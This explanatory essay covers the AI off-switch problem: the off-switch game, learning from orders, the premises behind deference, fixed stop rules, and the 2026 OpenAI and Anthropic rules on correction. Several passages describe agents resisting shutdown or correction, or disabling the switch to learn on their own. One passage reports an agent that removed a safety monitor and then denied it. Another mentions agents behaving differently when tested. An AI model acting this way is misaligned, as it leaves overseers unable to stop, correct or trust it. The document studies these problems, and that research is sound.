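An agent may also be able to prevent a person from stopping it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse whether it would have a reason to. A robot is considering an action with value U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act immediately, so that the human has no chance to intervene
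- switch itself off, which has a value of 0
- announce the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

The robot's goal is to maximise value for the human. A rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0:

value of waiting = average of max(U, 0)

value of the best alternative = max(average of U, 0)

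Waiting is never worse than acting immediately, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action's value, U, could be either positive or negative. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 80% and −2 with probability 20%. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 on average, because the human blocks the action when it is worth −2.

This depends on the human's choice being connected to U. If the switch went off at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. It also depends on how often the human makes mistakes. In the example, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.8(1 − e) − 0.4e, which exceeds 0.4 only if e is below one third. This limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

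| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version of the last row, that for a robot with no uncertainty about U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Their main model uses a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about U are normal with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait is then:

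σ² × (how strongly the human's choice responds to U) − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the robot's expected loss if the human's decisions to overrule it were independent of U.

Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot would also refuse to defer to a competent adult.

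Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty about what the customer wanted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to choose good actions, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead lets the robot learn from the human's orders. In each round, a human who sometimes makes mistakes orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human values and then chooses the best action for that estimate.

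If the second robot's model of the human is correct, it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys, and it does better unless the human is perfectly rational. This is because many past orders together are better evidence than the latest one alone, as in credibility theory. Eventually the second robot obeys only the orders that really are best. When the human makes more errors, the eventual gain from disobedience is larger but takes longer to appear.

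The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves something out. Suppose the delivery robot models people's wishes as speed multiplied by a weight, and someone orders it to drive at half speed. Full speed scores highest if the weight is positive, and the slowest speed does if it is negative. No weight makes half speed the single best choice, so the robot never obeys, however often the person repeats the order. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than they needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

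Whether a robot obeys a first order also depends on how it estimates the human's preferences. A Bayesian robot may reject even a reasonable first order because it starts from a prior. A robot that uses maximum likelihood has no prior, which corresponds to Z = 1, and chooses the preferences that best explain the orders. It obeys any first order that some set of preferences could justify. Its actions also don't depend on how error-prone it assumes the human to be, whereas a Bayesian robot may choose the wrong action if that assumption is wrong.

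Milli and colleagues use this to detect missing features. The robot always obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it finds the preferences that best explain that order alone and checks whether acting on them would reproduce the order. If the check often fails, the model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when the model was complete. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience while their models are unreliable.

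### What the argument for deference assumes

The argument that uncertainty will make an agent defer has five premises:

1. The agent is trying to do what people want.
2. It is uncertain what that is.
3. People's orders are good evidence about it.
4. The agent's model of people is roughly right.
5. The agent cannot get the same evidence while avoiding the off switch.

The goal in the first premise is built into the off-switch game, but a pretrained agent may not have it. A robot trained to imitate demonstrators, for instance, doesn't necessarily treat an order as evidence about anything.

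*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that an agent facing a human of limited rationality will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. Learning from corrections reduces that uncertainty, so the agent has less and less reason to defer. This is harmless if the corrections were sound, but if all the supervisors shared a bias, the agent becomes confident in their mistake and may resist the first person who could correct it.

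The premise about orders does not depend on the original paper's assumption of bell curves. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) derives the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and shows that it depends on only five statistics. This generalizes the theory but does not make the robot more likely to defer.

The case is harder when the agent has information the human lacks. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues showed that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist being switched off. The delivery robot might detect a car that its operator cannot see and refuse to stop in the road. It would be right to refuse, but the operator could not distinguish this refusal from one caused by a faulty sensor.

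The most vulnerable premise is that the agent's model is roughly right. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Carey's objection that an agent with a wrong prior about people's values or rationality can resist correction even inside a framework designed to prevent this. The robot that never obeys an order to drive at half speed is a small example. Some of the model errors that corrections are meant to fix also make the agent disregard corrections.

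Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the last premise. If an agent can learn what people want in another way, it may prefer to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide on its own. A coding agent with access to a developer's messages has many other ways to learn what the developer wants.

Other researchers have tried to avoid relying on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies the agent's goal so that it accepts updates. The paper points out that the off-switch result requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals, but its own method works for an agent aware of its own existence. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several goals in strict order, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for violating a higher goal. Nayebi proves that a small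 set of such goals guarantees deference in a version of the off-switch game where the human and the agent have different information.

### The case for a fixed rule

The simplest alternative is to require the agent to stop whenever an authorised person tells it to, however confident it is in the action. The case for this rule is strongest when the people responsible for the agent cannot check that confidence.

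The agent described earlier estimates the risk of its commands at 0.01%. If it is right, always obeying stop orders gives an expected loss of 0.05 per command, mostly from false alarms, while ignoring them gives 0.002. If the true risk is 2%, obeying gives 0.11 and ignoring gives 0.4. Always obeying therefore raises the expected loss by about 0.05 in the first case and lowers it by about 0.29 in the second, so it is the better rule if there is more than a 14% chance that the true risk is 2%.

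An agent that included this possibility in its own estimate would reach the same decision without a rule. The rule is useful because an overconfident agent probably leaves the possibility out, while developers who have seen other agents make confident mistakes can account for it.

A rule that the agent should always stop when told to also makes failures easier to recognise, because any refusal is then a fault. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a system has complicated goals of its own, people can't treat its refusal to cooperate as a clear warning sign, because it might be malfunctioning or it might have a good reason.

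### The case against it

A fixed rule prevents the agent from acting on information its supervisor lacks. It also makes the agent obey mistaken orders, including those of a child who finds the controls. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that designers should define the desired behaviour relative to specific circumstances, since stopping on request may be right in some and wrong in others. A rule could allow for this with exceptions, for example by letting a robot finish crossing the road before it stops, but the agent would still have to judge whether each exception applies.

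Orders can also be malicious. Someone who steals a supervisor's password could halt the agent, causing a loss of 1 each time. If the rule covered every order, not just orders to stop, the same person could make the agent run harmful commands, causing a loss of 20 each time. The argument for unconditional compliance is therefore much stronger for orders to stop than for orders in general. Corrections that change the agent permanently fall in between, because a forged one could keep doing damage long after the password is changed.

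Even an agent with a rule to stop when told must still decide whether the person telling it is authorised. An agent with a strong reason to continue might be biased towards deciding that they are not. A physical switch that cuts a robot's power avoids this problem, as does a separate program that can end a coding agent's process, provided the agent cannot interfere with the switch or program.

### Rules in published model specifications

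AI companies have begun to publish rules on how their models should respond to correction. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the company's rulebook on 29 October 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) describes the rulebook's section on human oversight in detail. OpenAI gives this section its highest level of authority, so developers and users cannot override it.

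The section requires the model, which OpenAI calls GPT, to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and to obey instructions to pause or stop a task. GPT must not hide relevant information, obstruct corrections or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly, and it must not undermine people's control over future models in these ways either. If it disagrees with a decision, it should raise its concerns through proper channels where these exist. The previous version, from August, already told GPT not to make avoiding shutdown a goal, but had no separate principle on cooperating with oversight.

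OpenAI's reason is that GPT can be wrong even when it is confident, so its judgement should not take priority over the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for it. This addresses the main weakness of the off-switch argument, because the agent's duty to stop does not weaken as it becomes more certain. GPT must still recognise which people are authorised and which decisions are legitimate.

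OpenAI's earlier post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the thinking behind this. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It wants them to follow a ranked set of instructions, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, but it reaches a similar conclusion about correction. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, like a conscientious objector, but it should not use illegitimate means to prevent an appropriate person from stopping an action or pausing the model. Resisting a stop order takes control away from people in a way that declining to act does not.

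For ordinary preferences, OpenAI's rules are more flexible. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT should carry over corrections from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat them, which means one correction should normally be enough. But it should distinguish what a user said from what it has inferred. In one example, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a cake. GPT should ask whether the user intends to make an exception. OpenAI considers it wrong either to place the order without comment or to refuse.

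Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes the new section on oversight but complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases. For stop orders, the hard cases would include a supervisor who is clearly mistaken and a task that is dangerous to abandon halfway.

Published rules also describe only what a company intends its models to do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully follow the document. A week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. One reason OpenAI gives for such gaps in general is that a model can behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

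Developers can check compliance by issuing stop orders at random, including when the agent is confident and has nearly finished. If it obeys all 300 of 300 orders, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate in similar situations is below 1%. This holds only if the agent doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI tries to prevent that with a rule that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or evaluation.
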